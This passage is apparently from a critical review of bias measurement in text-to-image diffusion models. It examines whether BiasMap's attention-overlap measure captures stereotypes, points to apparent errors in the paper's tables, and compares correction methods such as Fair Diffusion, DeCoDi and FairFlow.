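| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.32 | 0.438 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.17 | 0.358 | 0.58 | 0.403 |
| h-space | 0.09 | 0.312 | 0.45 | 0.388 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.35 | 0.411 |
| The word "diverse" in the prompt | 0.28 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Negative prompting | 0.38 | 0.333 | – | – |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| Fair Diffusion and BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.240 |
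| ITI-GEN and BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.191 | 0.57 | 0.229 |

Fair Diffusion best supports the argument that balanced output can hide a bias. It nearly balances men and women, yet the overlap between gender and occupation rises slightly, equivalent to going from about 16 shared locations to 17 in a picture with 100 locations. The overlap rises for 19 of the 20 occupations.

Other rows fit the argument less well, because some methods that balance the output also reduce the overlap. The h-space method brought the risk difference down to 0.09 and also lowered the overlap. Adding the word "diverse" to the prompt lowered the overlap even more. Still, only BiasMap brings it close to the level for random regions.

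BiasMap's low overlap is expected, because its guidance directly minimises overlap. The guidance also changed the images a lot. FID, measured against the unmodified model's images, was 44.89 for gender and 46.78 for race. In a test on five occupations, it rose from about 43 to over 100 when Chakraborty and colleagues increased λ from 100 to 400.

### Errors in the tables

The figures for race are particularly uncertain. The appendix values for the bare model average 0.441 across the 20 occupations, so the 0.414 in the main table is probably a typo with two digits swapped. If so, the overlap for race fell very slightly with Fair Diffusion, from 0.441 to 0.438, instead of rising. The paper also defines risk difference for two groups and doesn't explain how it applies to four.

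The results for Fair Diffusion combined with BiasMap are not usable. The average overlap is 0.303 for gender and 0.390 for race in the appendix, but 0.189 and 0.240 in the main table. The gender and race tables list the same 20 risk differences for this combination. Nineteen of them also equal Fair Diffusion's risk differences for race multiplied by 25/36, which is very unlikely if they were measured independently.

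The gender figures for the bare model and for Fair Diffusion, which matter most for the argument about hidden bias, do match the appendix.

It's also unclear which methods two of the baselines use. For h-space, Chakraborty and colleagues cite a method that guides generation towards a chosen distribution of groups, but they describe the self-supervised search for directions at the U-Net's bottleneck. For UCE, they cite the weight edit of that name, but they describe the distribution guidance. The descriptions seem to be shifted by one reference, and the paper links to no code that would show which methods were run. If the labels are right, the UCE row is a weight edit; if the descriptions are right, both rows are training-free interventions. The table therefore can't be used to compare the two families.

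### Whether overlap measures a stereotype

Gender and occupation may share a region even in a model with no stereotypes. The prompts are for "the face of" a nurse or an architect, and gender is most visible in the face, so such a model could attend to the face for both words. In one example, BiasMap lowers the overlap by moving the region for "architect" from the face to signs of the profession, while the region for "gender" stays on the face. That changes where the occupation appears in the picture, and it could happen whether the architect is male or female.

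The measure also doesn't show which gender a model favors. Because it uses the word "gender", a model that always draws nurses as women could have the same overlap as one that always draws them as men. In the second text, "gender" comes after the occupation, and CLIP's text encoder mixes earlier words into later ones, which may inflate the overlap.

In the bare model, the most skewed occupations don't have the most overlap, although they should if overlap measured stereotypes. Across the 20 occupations, the correlation between the risk difference and the overlap is about −0.3 for gender and close to zero for race. Mechanics have a risk difference of 0.88 for gender, a split of 94 to 6, but an overlap of only 0.175, which is what random regions would give. Journalists are almost perfectly balanced, with a risk difference of 0.02, but have an overlap of 0.434.

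Chakraborty and colleagues mixed two tables when they presented journalists as a striking case of hidden racial bias, with balanced output and high overlap. They took the risk difference from the gender table and the overlap from the race table. The risk difference for race is 0.98, so the output is not racially balanced. The balanced gender figure comes from the model without any correction that could be hiding a bias, so the simplest explanation is that overlap and skew are different things.

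To validate the measure, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the region for "race" with those for eight other words. Overlap was higher for words closer in meaning to "race", ranging from 0.25 for "language" to 0.40 for "ethnicity". This is evidence that overlap reflects similarity between text embeddings, as expected, because the keys come from those embeddings. It doesn't validate overlap as a measure of stereotypes. "Race" also overlaps more with "firefighter" (0.566) than with "ethnicity".

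They also checked how well a classifier could recognise gender from only the region for "gender". Accuracy stayed above 98% when the region covered the top 30% of locations. But when it covered about a quarter of the picture, the classifier recognised gender equally well from the remaining three-quarters. So the map marks an area that is enough to recognise gender, though gender is also visible elsewhere.

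Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the overlap separately at each resolution of the U-Net. At the block they identify with the bottleneck, the overlap for five occupations was only 0.15 to 0.19, about the level of random regions. They interpret this as a partial separation of gender from occupation. But researchers can control gender by adding a direction to the bottleneck activations, so low overlap at a layer doesn't mean gender has no influence there.

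BiasMap's guidance comes closest to a causal test, because it changes the overlap without changing the prompt. The overlap for gender fell almost to the random level, but the risk difference fell only from 0.59 to 0.48, which is still a split of 74 to 26 on average. Most of the gender skew therefore doesn't depend on the overlap. For race, the risk difference fell much further, from 0.82 to 0.38. Overlap may matter more for race, or any correction that changes the pictures this much may also change who appears in them. A control that disturbed the latent equally strongly in a random direction could distinguish these explanations.

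### Signs of the association in other places

Training-free balancing methods, including BiasMap, leave the association in the model's weights, so the lower overlap BiasMap achieves applies only while the intervention is running. It is unclear whether the association still affects the images while an intervention is balancing the output.

When DeCoDi targeted the age of CEOs, 96.5% of them were still men, and when it targeted the race of firefighters, 99.5% were men. These results show how narrow the correction is, but they don't show that the targeted association persists, because DeCoDi didn't target gender in either case.

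Its side effects, such as changes in age, are more informative. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that these changes occur because the attributes are entangled in the model's latent space, so that changing one changes others. For nurses, the change in age has a simpler explanation, because the description to avoid contains "young female", and steering away from it would make the nurses older anyway. But the description for firefighters lists only features such as pale skin and blonde hair, not age, and the share of young firefighters still fell from 68.5% to 26.5%. This is behavioural evidence that the model links race and age in pictures of firefighters, or at least that this correction can't change one without the other.

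A correction may also fail to carry over to other prompts. The gender direction from López Olmos and colleagues worked for doctors but hardly for other professions. Their skin-tone directions had a strong effect on the prompt they were made for, raising the share of black men in images of "a photo of a man" from 8% to 95%. FairFlow's vectors carry over better. They improved balance for 100 occupations that Chen and colleagues hadn't used to learn them, and for 50 prompts with more complex scenes.

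Stereotypes can also appear in the surroundings. For "A wealthy African man and his house", SDXL drew mansions with thatched roofs and Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mud huts. Counting the men and women, or the racial groups, in these pictures would not reveal the stereotype. López Olmos and colleagues applied a direction learned by comparing this prompt with one that omitted "African", and thatched roofs became less common. The prompt "a picture of a wedding" mostly produced Western weddings, and a direction learned from Indian weddings raised the share of Indian weddings by 33 percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, which found that gender affects where Stable Diffusion places objects and how it composes images.

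These findings suggest a way to test balanced output. If half the generated nurses are now men, a researcher can compare their age, clothing, equipment and surroundings with those of the women. A systematic difference would show that gender still affects how the model depicts a nurse, even though the risk difference is zero.

López Olmos and colleagues give one example in which an internal measure doesn't match the output. After their correction, the pictures of the wealthy African man showed men in suits in front of their houses, but "poverty-stricken" and "underprivileged" were among the attributes most similar to the prompt in CLIP's representation space. The correction changes only the starting noise, so the text encoder represents the prompt as before. The example shows that a biased text embedding need not produce a biased picture. It is weak evidence of a stereotype in the embedding,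 though, because opposites such as wealth and poverty often appear in similar contexts and can therefore have similar embeddings.

FairFlow provides evidence from inside the network while an intervention is running. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text features change from layer to layer because they attend to the image being generated. Chen and colleagues ran three prompts with the same starting noise. One named only an occupation, one added the stereotypical group, and one added the opposite group. The text features of the occupation-only prompt soon became more similar to those of the stereotypical prompt. When FairFlow steered the image activations, the text features also moved towards the opposite group, although FairFlow hadn't edited them.

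Chen and colleagues conclude that FairFlow interrupts a loop in which text and image reinforce the stereotype. If they are right, balancing changes how the run unfolds and not only the final picture. But the text features may just follow the image. Once a picture begins to show a man, text features that attend to it should resemble those of a prompt that specifies a man, whether or not they help to produce him. Comparing the steered runs with unsteered runs that happened to produce the less common group would help distinguish these explanations. If the text features moved in the same way in the unsteered runs, their movement would be little more evidence about the stereotype than the finished picture is.
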